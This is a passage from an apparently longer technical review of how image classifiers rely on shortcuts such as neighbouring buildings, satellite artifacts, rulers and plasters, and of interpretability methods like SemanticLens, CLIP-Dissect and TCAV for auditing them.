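The strongest evidence that models rely on a shortcut comes from building damage assessment, in which models compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. Damage comes in clusters, so a model can score well by judging a building by its neighbours. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, tested nine models on xBD, a benchmark with 53,850 labelled buildings in its test set. Every model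 missed between a third and half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

Such buildings might be harder to judge, so the researchers moved buildings to new surroundings without changing their pixels. They pasted 500 intact buildings among badly damaged ones and 500 damaged buildings among intact ones, using vacant ground in other pictures. Each site had at least four buildings within about 30 metres, either all intact or all badly damaged. In disasters other than floods, the seven models tested called 73% to 87% of the intact buildings damaged after the move. The models still called only 11% to 23% of the damaged buildings damaged when they stood among intact ones.

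The visible seam that pasting can leave would not by itself make intact buildings look damaged and damaged ones look intact. When a model was given only the building and a thin rim around it, its predictions barely changed after the building was pasted into new surroundings, which shows that the pasted buildings were still recognisable. When the building was removed and only its damaged surroundings were left, the usual models classified 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

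The shortcut does not explain every miss. Even the model given only the building missed 38% to 46% of the isolated destroyed buildings, perhaps because they are rare in the training data and look different from widespread destruction. In floods, a house's surroundings are proper evidence, because the official damage scale counts water around a house as damage.

An earlier remedy was to train models on artificial pictures with one damaged building pasted into an intact scene. Guo and colleagues found that a model trained this way detected 88% of pasted buildings in similar test pictures. But it did no better overall on real buildings that differed from their neighbours, apparently because it had learned to recognise the pasting.

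Models that map land cover also use what lies next to an area. Willbo, Pirinen and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Color and Texture Distortions on Earth Observation Data*, tested three trained models on OpenEarthMap, a collection of aerial and satellite images from 44 countries. They shuffled the pixels inside areas of one class, such as bare ground, which destroyed the texture. In one example, the model then misclassified the interior of the area but still got the edge right. When they also replaced everything outside the class with a uniform colour, it misclassified the edge too. Hiding the surroundings lowered accuracy even without shuffling, though some of that loss may come from the unnatural uniform colour, and using context is not always a shortcut.

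### New regions, seasons and sensors

A model that does worse in a new region may have relied on a local cue, but roofs, crops and roads also look different from place to place, and the new region may contain types the model has never seen. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, built a dataset to measure such drops and found that recent training methods meant to prevent them still performed weakly. Their results don't establish what caused the drops. In radar images, accuracy can drop without any shortcut because a vehicle returns a different echo from a different angle, which would affect even a model that looked only at the vehicle. In Shaya's experiments, average accuracy was 57% when the test angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees.

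One small case suggests that a model can mistake a seasonal change for damage. Guo and colleagues ran three models on pictures of İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes. On the town's outskirts, snow had brightened the ground between the two pictures, and one model called 11 of the 38 intact buildings there damaged. When the researchers combined it with two models trained to judge the building itself, the false alarms fell to two. The snow probably caused the other nine, although nobody edited it out to check.

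Satellites also leave artifacts in their images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record the ground in strips along their orbits, but users receive the images as fixed square tiles. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) explains that one orbit may cover only part of a tile, and filling the rest may require images from other days. Some radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites have noise along their borders. *Standardized Analysis Ready (STAR) data cube for high-resolution Flood mapping* (2023) reports that this noise affects over 800,000 products, all from before March 2018, and can cause errors at the edges. A model could also use the noise to estimate roughly how old an image is.

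Dataset builders often remove such images by hand. *The SEN1-2 Dataset for Deep Learning in SAR-Optical Data Fusion* (2018) describes discarding scenes with large empty areas or badly distorted colours. But cleaning can also create a shortcut. In the flood dataset used in *Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), images from North Alabama had gaps where the satellite had not covered the ground, and those from Nebraska had a distinct colour range. The researchers filtered out noisy images but kept one with gaps because it contained some flooding. If a whole dataset were filtered this way, images with gaps would remain only if they showed flooding, so gaps would predict floods.

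None of these four works tests whether a model relies on the artifacts. The studies here also don't measure the effect of a watermark or place name printed over map imagery, which would be the closest match to the horse watermark.

### Concept searches on satellite models

In *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) searched two models that score neighbourhoods from aerial images, one for household income in Paris and one for liveability in 13 Dutch cities. They used TCAV, which finds a direction for a concept in a layer's activations and tests how moving along it changes the score. They used example images from French land-cover maps to define seven concepts: water, vegetation, agriculture, sealed surfaces, and three densities of housing.

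Moving towards "vegetation" raised the predicted income most in areas that were already rich. The researchers read this as a sign that urban residents value scarce greenery. Vegetation could equally be a proxy for income, which the model has to infer because it isn't visible from the air. The list of concepts contained no artifacts, so the study could not have found that the model relied on tile borders or differences between cameras.

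In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) studied location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a list of numbers describing the place. They trained sparse autoencoders on these lists and looked at satellite pictures of the places where each feature was most active. For several of the features whose pictures looked most alike, these were Sentinel-2 images around Greenland with visual artifacts.

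The search found the artifact in the image collection without anyone having to list it beforehand, which is encouraging. But it did not establish that an encoder had learned the artifact. A location encoder receives only coordinates, so a feature that simply responds to Greenland would bring up the same flawed images. The researchers also did not test whether any prediction depended on the artifact.

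Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that describe every 10-metre pixel of land with a list of numbers. Researchers often name a language model's features by having another model read the text that activates them. A satellite pixel has no text, so Benson and colleagues compared the features with existing maps of things like cropland and water, sorted into 20 groups. In their main test on AlphaEarth, 80% of the active features matched no group.

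Not all of those 80% are artifacts, or even hard to explain. To match a group, a feature generally had to be active on at least 30% of the group's pixels, but each feature is active on only about 1.6% of pixels on average. A feature for one kind of forest would fail that test. The researchers measured specificity by the share of features that matched at most one group, which was 89% for an autoencoder with a random, untrained dictionary and 88% for the trained one. An auditor therefore can't conclude that features represent anything the model has learned just because they are specific.

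### Why many of these cues are hard to name

A semantic model for aerial images needs captions, which usually describe what is on the ground. Betti and colleagues matched text to three of their location encoders using 10.5 million satellite images captioned by GPT-4o. They described each place with a few words from a list of the 2,000 most common single nouns in the captions. The results were uneven. One encoder gave "tundra" for Siberia along with words unrelated to geography, and another gave mostly incoherent words for Paris. The list had only single words, so it could not include "swath gap" or "border noise."

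SARCLIP is an image-and-text model made for SAR (radar) images. In Shaya's early tests, its features, used without further training, were much worse at recognising MSTAR vehicles than networks trained for the task. This result is little evidence of how well it handles artifacts, and neither study tested whether its model could name one. An auditor could easily check this by giving the semantic model images with and without a known gap and seeing whether those with the gap score higher for "missing data".

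Better captions would solve only part of the problem. Ordinary CLIP takes images with three colour channels, so a cue in one of the 200 bands of Indian Pines may be lost before the image reaches the semantic model. Obadic and colleagues also point out that objects lose their shape in coarser images, and that the meaning of a term like "forest" varies between studies.

In the damage models, the shortcut and the proper evidence share a name. A search for "rubble" could find the right component without showing whether the model uses rubble on the building, which is evidence of damage, or rubble next door, which is not. The leak in crop mapping is even harder to find by searching concepts, because the cue is a patch's resemblance to one in the training set, and that resemblance consists of the same crop spectra the model is supposed to use. Checking how the developers split the scene would expose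 the leak in minutes.

Image records can help auditors identify shortcuts that are hard to describe in words, as with the hospital signatures in X-rays. Satellite images usually come with coordinates, a date, a sensor and an orbit, and an auditor can compare each component's activity with these, as Benson and colleagues compared features with maps. An auditor who finds a match would still need to test whether the model relies on it, because crops, climate and building styles also vary with location.

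## Searching a model's components with words

Rulers, plasters and watermarks have everyday names, so an auditor can type a name and search for components that match it. SemanticLens, a tool from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Germany, makes this possible. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a kind of search engine for the inside of a neural network. The figures below come from the January 2025 preprint. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 14 August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*.

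### Earlier ways to name a neuron

An early method needed people to label pictures pixel by pixel. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. For each channel of a network, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then measured how far those areas overlapped with the outlines of each concept:

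$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the area marked for channel $k$ in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people labelled as concept $c$. A score above 0.04 counted as a match, so the two areas had to share only 4% of the ground they covered together. Where a channel had a meaning that people could agree on, crowd workers approved 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, but only 37% in the first.

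The method can only find concepts that somebody has outlined. Bau and colleagues warn that a channel that responds to any other concept will score badly, even if its meaning is obvious to a person. An auditor who wanted to search for "hospital tag" would first have to outline tags in a set of X-rays.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for outlines. They ran the same unlabelled pictures through the network and through CLIP. Each neuron then had a list of activations, one per picture, and each word had a list of CLIP scores,

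$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j,$$

where $I_i$ is CLIP's list of numbers for picture $i$ and $T_j$ is its list for word $j$. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. If a neuron is active on the pictures that score highly for "ruler", its label is "ruler". Adding a word to the search costs almost nothing, and Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. They labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in four minutes. When they checked 500 random neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5%.

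CLIP-Dissect uses one activation per neuron for each whole picture, so it can fail to distinguish concepts that occur together. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes. Both are active on portraits, so their lists of activations look much the same. A ruler that always lies beside a mole presents a similar problem.

### How SemanticLens ranks components

SemanticLens uses only the pictures that activate a component most, and crops them to the part that caused the activation. The auditor runs the auditing dataset $D$ through the model and keeps, for each component $k$, the $m$ pictures with the highest activation. A method called concept relevance propagation, or CRP, then produces a heatmap for that component. It works like the layer-wise relevance propagation in the horse study, but can start from a single neuron instead of the model's output. The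 crops form the component's set of examples,

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \{\,\text{crop}_k(x) : x \in \text{top}_m(k, D)\,\}.$$

Each crop keeps every area whose attribution is more than 1% of the highest value in the heatmap. For a neuron that responds to rulers, the crops would ideally show strips of ruler and little or none of the mole.

Next, a semantic model $F$ turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the auditor averages the lists:

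$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x).$$

The average, $\vartheta_k$, places the component in the same space as words. Averaging keeps what the crops share and tends to cancel out backgrounds that differ between them.

An average can also fall between unrelated things, for instance if half the crops show rulers and half show hair. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure a component's clarity, which is the average similarity between pairs of its $n$ crops:

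$$\text{clarity}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad v_i = F(x_i).$$

In tests, this and two related measures agreed fairly well with crowd workers' ratings, with correlations above 0.74. An auditor can take a low value as a sign that the component's place in the space may mean little.

The auditor then embeds the query. SemanticLens puts the word into a few templates, such as "a ruler" and "an image of a close up of ruler", and averages the resulting lists to give $q$. It does the same with the word left out, which gives $q_\varnothing$, the empty prompt. The component's score is

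$$a_k(q) = \cos(q, \vartheta_k) - \cos(q_\varnothing, \vartheta_k),$$

and the auditor sorts the components by it. The subtraction removes similarity that has nothing to do with the concept. Without it, any component whose crops are close-up photographs would partly match "an image of a close up of ruler" because of the words "close up".

Here is a small example for the query "ruler" in a skin-lesion model. All the numbers are invented.

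| Neuron | What its crops show | Similarity to "ruler" | Similarity to empty prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tick marks along an edge | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| B | Dark hairs | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| C | Plain brown moles | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| D | Blue plasters | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

Neuron C has the highest similarity to "ruler", but it is almost as close to the empty prompt, so it drops to third place. The neuron for tick marks comes first. The neuron for hairs comes second, perhaps because thin dark lines look a little like tick marks. The hair neuron would pass the threshold of 0.025 that Dreyer and colleagues used in one experiment, so an auditor who did not look at the crops would count it as a second ruler neuron.

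The search always ranks some component first, even in a model with no ruler neuron. The auditor therefore needs the ranking and the threshold, and has to look at the crops of every component that passes it.

### The watermark neuron that matched no label

Dreyer and colleagues first tried the search on ResNet50v2, a more thoroughly trained version of ResNet-50. It was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used Mobile-CLIP, a lighter relative of CLIP, as their semantic model. The query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance, so finding them on purpose is progress. But nobody has a full list of the watermark neurons in this network, so we can't tell from this result how many the search missed.

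SemanticLens can also label each component with its best match from a list, or leave it unlabelled if no label scores above the threshold. For example, 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the network's last feature layer matched "dog" better than any other label.

The researchers used labelling to study how the network recognises the class "Ox". They used CRP to score each neuron's contribution to the "Ox" output and dropped the neurons that contributed little. They then tried to label the rest from a list of 56 phrases, such as "horns", "hooves", "plowing" and "Hinduism". Several relevant neurons matched none of the phrases. From the image crops, the researchers found a neuron for palm trees, one for Indian people and one for watermarks. All three co-occur with oxen in ImageNet, where many of the ox photographs show farmers at work. The watermark neuron was also highly relevant to the classes "Lakeland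 terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe".

The cause was almost certainly the list, whose 56 phrases did not include "watermark". The researchers' general list of several hundred labels also lacked the word, although it included "lettering texture" and "Chinese text". The semantic model could evidently handle the word, because the direct query had found watermark neurons in the same network. When the researchers later added "copyright watermark" to a list for the same class, SemanticLens matched it to a relevant neuron.

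A person therefore had to find this shortcut candidate by looking at pictures before the search could confirm it. SemanticLens had already set aside the neurons that it could label and those that hardly affected "Ox", which left far fewer than the full 2,048 to inspect. The number left to inspect is this small only if most of the relevant neurons have a label.

### Valid, spurious and unexpected components

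For a full audit, the auditor writes two lists. One contains valid concepts, which are proper evidence for the class, and the other contains spurious ones. For "Ox", the valid list included "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious list included "cart", "palm tree" and "copyright watermark". Each component gets its best score on each list:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{q \in V_{\text{valid}}} a_k(q), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{q \in V_{\text{spur}}} a_k(q).$$

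The auditor hopes to see components that score above zero only on the valid list. A positive score on the spurious list is a warning. Some components score above zero on both lists, for instance if they respond to an ox pulling a cart. Components that score above zero on neither list are unexpected, and the auditor has to inspect them by hand, as the researchers did with the watermark neuron. The auditor can then add what they find to one of the lists for the next audit.

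Because each score is a maximum, adding phrases to a list can raise it but never lower it. An auditor who lists fifty artifacts and ten signs of disease will find more "spurious" components partly because the first list is longer. The number of spurious components is therefore a poor way to compare two models unless the same lists are used for both.

The audit also weights each component by relevance. Dreyer and colleagues used the highest relevance that a neuron reached on any test picture, not its average. This helps reveal rare artifacts, such as a watermark that decides the answer in only a few pictures, but a single odd picture can also make a neuron look important.

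The "Ox" audit found relevant neurons for carts, palm trees, Indian people and watermarks alongside those for horns and fur. The same audit of VGG-16, an older network, found neurons for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. Relevance was also much more spread out in VGG-16, where a single neuron carried at most 8.0% of it, compared with up to 60.8% in the ResNet. Auditors of a model like VGG-16 have more neurons to check, and more of them match neither list because they respond to several things or to something abstract.

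Dreyer and colleagues then compared the ResNet's neurons with valid concepts for 26 more classes. In every class, some relevant neurons matched the background or a spurious feature instead. A neuron for snow contributed to "shovel", one for children to "screwdriver", and one for dark-skinned people to "steel drum". The last association could make the model treat people unfairly, and accuracy scores would not have revealed it.

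The claim that this happens in every class is less well supported than the individual examples. Each class had only about 15 valid phrases, so a neuron for a genuine feature that nobody had listed would also fail to match. Relevance is also only an attribution score, which doesn't test whether the model relies on a feature. For "Ox", the researchers also tested the model with generated pictures of the spurious features.

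### Scale bars, plasters and red skin in a melanoma model

In the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 they had trained to separate melanoma from all other skin lesions. The pictures came from the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has 25,331 magnified photographs of lesions. The researchers searched the 512 neurons of the penultimate layer, using a test set of 2,533 pictures as the auditing dataset.

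Most of the valid concepts came from the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors use for melanoma. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The valid list included phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", along with signs of other skin conditions. The spurious list had about two dozen phrases for artifacts that earlier studies had reported, including hairs, plasters, rulers, ink and dark corners.

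To cover phrases like "blue-white veil", the researchers used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, which studies why medical classifiers fail when features such as the hospital or the patient's age no longer predict the disease. They trained it on ISIC pictures with descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as input. The audited classifier was also trained on ISIC pictures, so WhyLesionCLIP was unusually well suited to this audit. It would probably help less at a hospital with different cameras and kinds of artifact.

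The search found neurons for real signs of melanoma, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks, and for regular borders, which suggest a harmless mole. It also found neurons for three cues that the researchers had listed as spurious:

| Neuron | Matching concept | Class it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | Measurement scale bar | Melanoma, slightly more than "other" |
| 508 | Blue plaster | "Other", strongly |
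| 272 | Red skin | "Other", strongly |

These three are only examples. When the researchers later tried to correct the model, they marked 40 of the layer's 512 neurons as spurious. An auditor who stops at the first match for each artifact could therefore miss most of the components involved.

The result for plasters fits the data, because no melanoma in the test set had a plaster beside it and a plaster therefore always indicated "other". A model that learned this could dismiss a melanoma because there was a plaster next to it, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

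The scale bar result is consistent with earlier studies of rulers and scale bars, but the difference in relevance between the two classes was small. On this evidence alone, an auditor should describe the scale bar as a possible shortcut and make a stronger claim only about the plaster.

Red skin is harder to classify. Dreyer and colleagues treat it as a background feature that should not affect the diagnosis, but several conditions in the "other" class affect blood vessels or are red themselves, so redness could sometimes be proper evidence. The researchers put "vascular lesion" on the list for other skin conditions and "vascular skin" on the spurious list. A semantic model may barely separate these two phrases, and a dermatologist would have to decide which list a given neuron belongs on.

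The query list included all three cues because others had already reported them, so the audit shows only that a word search can find known artifacts in a medical model and indicate which class they support.

### What the auditor has to decide

The preprint's abstract describes SemanticLens as "operating without human input". The project page's phrase, "minimal human input", is more accurate, because a person still writes the lists, inspects the unexpected components and chooses the settings, several of which can change the result.

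Dreyer and colleagues compared some of them with a test of how faithful the labels are. They had an image generator make 40 pictures for every label $t$ on a list and measured each neuron's average activation $r_k(t)$ on them. The score for giving neuron $k$ the label $t$ is

$$\phi_k(t) = \frac{r_k(t) - \min_{t'} r_k(t')}{\max_{t'} r_k(t') - \min_{t'} r_k(t')},$$

which is 1 if no other label on the list activates the neuron more strongly, and 0 if none activates it less. The table gives averages over 200 neurons in the last feature layer of two networks, with three lists of labels. PACO is a collection with many labelled object parts, and Broden is the merged collection from Network Dissection.

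| Network and label list | Random labels | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, PACO | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, PACO | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Both methods did far better than random labels, and neither was clearly better than the other. SemanticLens did slightly better on object parts in both networks, possibly because cropping helps with things that fill only a small part of a picture. That is encouraging for rulers and tags, which are also small. With the other two lists, it did worse than CLIP-Dissect on VGG-16, which matters because the melanoma model was also a VGG-16. None of the lists was made up of artifacts, though, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well either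 method would label artifacts.

**Layer.** In the first of the ResNet's four blocks of layers, SemanticLens's labels scored an average of 0.53 with the Broden list, barely better than the 0.51 for random labels. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, which few of the words on such lists describe. Late layers also suit an audit because a match there is more likely to affect the output, as the experiment with the planted microscope-lens artifact suggested.

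**Type of component.** Dreyer and colleagues searched single neurons, a choice supported by an earlier experiment. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the 256 channels of one layer, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%, although the mixed channels contained the same information. This shows that single channels are easier to match to concepts than random directions are, but it doesn't test them against carefully chosen directions. The same search also works on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may be easier to interpret than neurons.

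A concept can also be spread across several features. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searched the sparse autoencoder features of an image generator for named objects. A separate model outlined the object in each picture, and Baker ranked the features by how much more active they were inside those outlines than inside the outlines of other objects. Baker then looked for the smallest group of up to 64 features that could distinguish the object from its surroundings nearly as well as all the features together. Nobody has yet shown that this works for artifacts in a classifier, but returning a group of components instead of just one would suit an audit well.

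**Auditing dataset and number of examples.** The dataset has to contain the artifact, preferably in more pictures than the number of examples collected per component. If only eight pictures show a plaster and the auditor collects 20 examples, at least 12 of the examples for a neuron that responds to plasters will show something else. On ImageNet, 30 examples were enough for a component's position in the semantic space to settle. The researchers used 20 for the melanoma model because the test set was much smaller. On average, the twentieth picture still activated a neuron at over 40% of its maximum. On VGG networks, collecting more examples did not improve the labels and sometimes made them worse, probably because VGG neurons respond to a wider mix of things.

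The auditor can also choose how to crop the examples. The researchers' software package, *SemanticLens* on PyPI, offers several ways of collecting examples, and the code in its introduction uses the one based on activation alone. Attribution-based cropping is probably a better choice for an auditor looking for small artifacts.

Putting a label into a template like "a photograph of a ruler" slightly raised the average faithfulness score in all six comparisons, from 0.50 to 0.54 in the best setup. Synonyms also take little effort to add. The melanoma list had five phrases for rulers alone, including "measuring scale" and "size marker", and separate entries for blue and orange plasters.

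The choice of concepts on the list matters more than how the auditor phrases them. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron corresponds to one ImageNet class, so the right label is known. They scored how close their labels were in meaning to the class names, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Labels drawn from common words were often close to the right answer but not exact. An auditor who expects a particular brand of scale bar or a particular hospital's tag should therefore add it to the list rather than rely on "object" or "text" to catch it.

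Dreyer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.025 for general labelling, 0.01 for labelling the "Ox" neurons and zero for separating valid from spurious components. A lower threshold finds more real matches but also more accidental ones, and the best value will differ between semantic models. An auditor can set the threshold by searching for things that cannot be in the pictures, such as "submarine" or "wedding cake" in a melanoma model. The highest scores for these queries show how well a component can match by accident, and a match for "ruler" should score well above them.

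The choice of semantic model made only a modest difference on ImageNet. The average faithfulness score was 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.49 with a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and the margins of error overlap. The choice matters much more in specialised fields. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the search works less well if the semantic model does not cover the field or has biases of its own, and that some fields have no suitable model. For those fields, they suggest using the audited model's own activations as the shared space. But an ordinary classifier cannot process text, so the auditor would have to search with pictures of the artifact instead of its name.

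## Searching with example images of an artifact

Some artifacts, such as raised shoulders, inverted brightness or the look of one hospital's scanner, are hard to search for with words, but an auditor can usually collect images with and without them. The auditor runs both sets through the model, records one layer's activations and looks for a direction that separates the sets. If nobody can see the difference, the auditor can use hospital records to sort the images, for example by scanner.

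### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest version is the linear probe described earlier. With $h$ again the list of activations, and $t$ equal to 1 if the picture contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't, the auditor fits

$$P(t = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

to some of the pictures and measures how well it predicts $t$ on the others. The held-out pictures are essential. In a layer of 512 neurons, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets totalling up to 513 pictures perfectly, even if the auditor sorted them by tossing a coin.

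The weights $w$ also define the direction in which the probe's score for the artifact rises fastest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random pictures and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary. An auditor can therefore use the same classifier in two ways. Its accuracy shows whether the layer encodes the artifact, and its CAV can be used to test how the output changes when the activations move in that direction.

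### Working out a TCAV score

That test is TCAV, short for testing with CAVs. Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1, let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for picture $x$, and let $s_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - s_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla s_k(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

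The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures with label $k$.

Here is an invented example with a layer of two neurons, a ruler CAV of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and five melanoma pictures. The gradient measures how fast the melanoma score rises as each neuron's activation increases.

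| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity to "ruler" | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | Yes |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | No |
| E | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Picture B counts as much as picture A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large, so a high score doesn't imply a large effect. In many networks, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The gradient at that layer is therefore the same for every picture, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, even when the effect is weak.

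A score of 0.8 also means little by itself, because even a CAV trained on two sets of random pictures will have some score. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures as the counterexamples each time. They accepted a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed reliably from 0.5. Another option is to compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures alone, which avoids assuming that meaningless directions average 0.5. In the ruler example, a score of 0.8 would be unremarkable if the random CAVs scored anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, but it would stand out if they all scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

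Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, then estimated how much each network relied on captions by testing it on pictures without them. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but their reliance on captions for cucumbers varied. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. This is encouraging for artifacts like printed text, but it covers only two classes and four small training runs.

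### When the direction is wrong

A classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. Suppose a ruler raises neuron 1 by one unit and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, while brighter lighting raises both. The ruler's true direction is $(1, 0)$. Subtracting some of neuron 2 cancels the lighting and lets the classifier detect rulers more reliably, so training may produce the direction $(1, -0.8)$. If the gradient of the melanoma score is $(0.5, 1)$, a ruler raises the score by 0.5 per unit, but the classifier's direction gives $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers lower the melanoma score.

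Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

Pahde and colleagues compared the difference of averages with classifiers on computer-generated birds in ten classes. A single part, such as the wings or beak, defined each class, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. With the difference of averages, TCAV showed the strongest possible dependence on that part in all three networks. With classifiers, it understated the dependence in two of them. Classifiers are better at deciding whether a picture contains the concept, so they recommend choosing the method that suits the purpose.

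The TCAV result can also depend on which layer is tested. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a melanoma classifier and made CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders from 70 pictures each. These CAVs separated their pictures with 80% to 90% accuracy, better than the CAVs for medical signs such as irregular streaks. But the ruler's TCAV score was above the random level in one layer and below it in a later one, even though the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues could therefore draw no conclusion about rulers, though an auditor who had tested only one of those layers would have reported a clear result.

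Such conflicts are a minority, but they are frequent enough to justify testing several layers. In an ImageNet network, Nicolson and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 14% of the combinations of concept and class they tested.

A CAV can encode the artifact's position in the example pictures along with the artifact itself. The CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the picture, and randomly flipping the examples improved its accuracy. If the hospital tag is in the top left of every example, the CAV may represent "tag in the top left" and be poor at detecting tags elsewhere.

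### False alarms from artifacts that go with the diagnosis

The main source of false alarms is a correlation between the artifact and the diagnosis in the auditing dataset. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures show melanoma, and 180 of the melanoma pictures but none of the others contain a ruler. Suppose also that the model has learned nothing about rulers, but one of its late layers separates melanoma from the other pictures perfectly. A probe that predicts a ruler whenever that layer indicates melanoma will be right on 980 of the 1,000 pictures. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.94. An auditor could easily mistake this for strong evidence of a ruler shortcut.

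The test on the clean melanoma model described earlier produced this error in a real network. When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between the microscope-lens artifact and the diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe assigned the unseen artifact up to 12% of the total importance, compared with about 6% under an equal split across the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. CAV scores stayed high but fluctuated.

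Two artifacts that occur together cause the same problem. Using the model trained with the microscope artifact in 40% of melanomas, Rane and colleagues added timestamps to some of the auditing pictures that had the microscope artifact. No training picture contained a timestamp. As the correlation between the two artifacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the probe's score for the timestamp also rose. The ordinary CAV's score varied between 0.5% and 11% across auditing datasets, while the difference-of-averages CAV's score stayed at about 9%. Subtracting averages cannot solve this problem, because if most pictures with the artifact are melanomas, the difference between the averages includes the difference between melanomas and other lesions.

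The comparison with random directions doesn't help either, because a CAV that has picked up melanoma will score high in every run. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with drawings of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles". But the network classified every striped triangle correctly, whatever its colour, so it probably wasn't using red.

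Concepts can also appear in a layer without any correlation in the auditing data. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. In one design, a probe still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word representations inherited from earlier training, and without them accuracy fell to about 61%.

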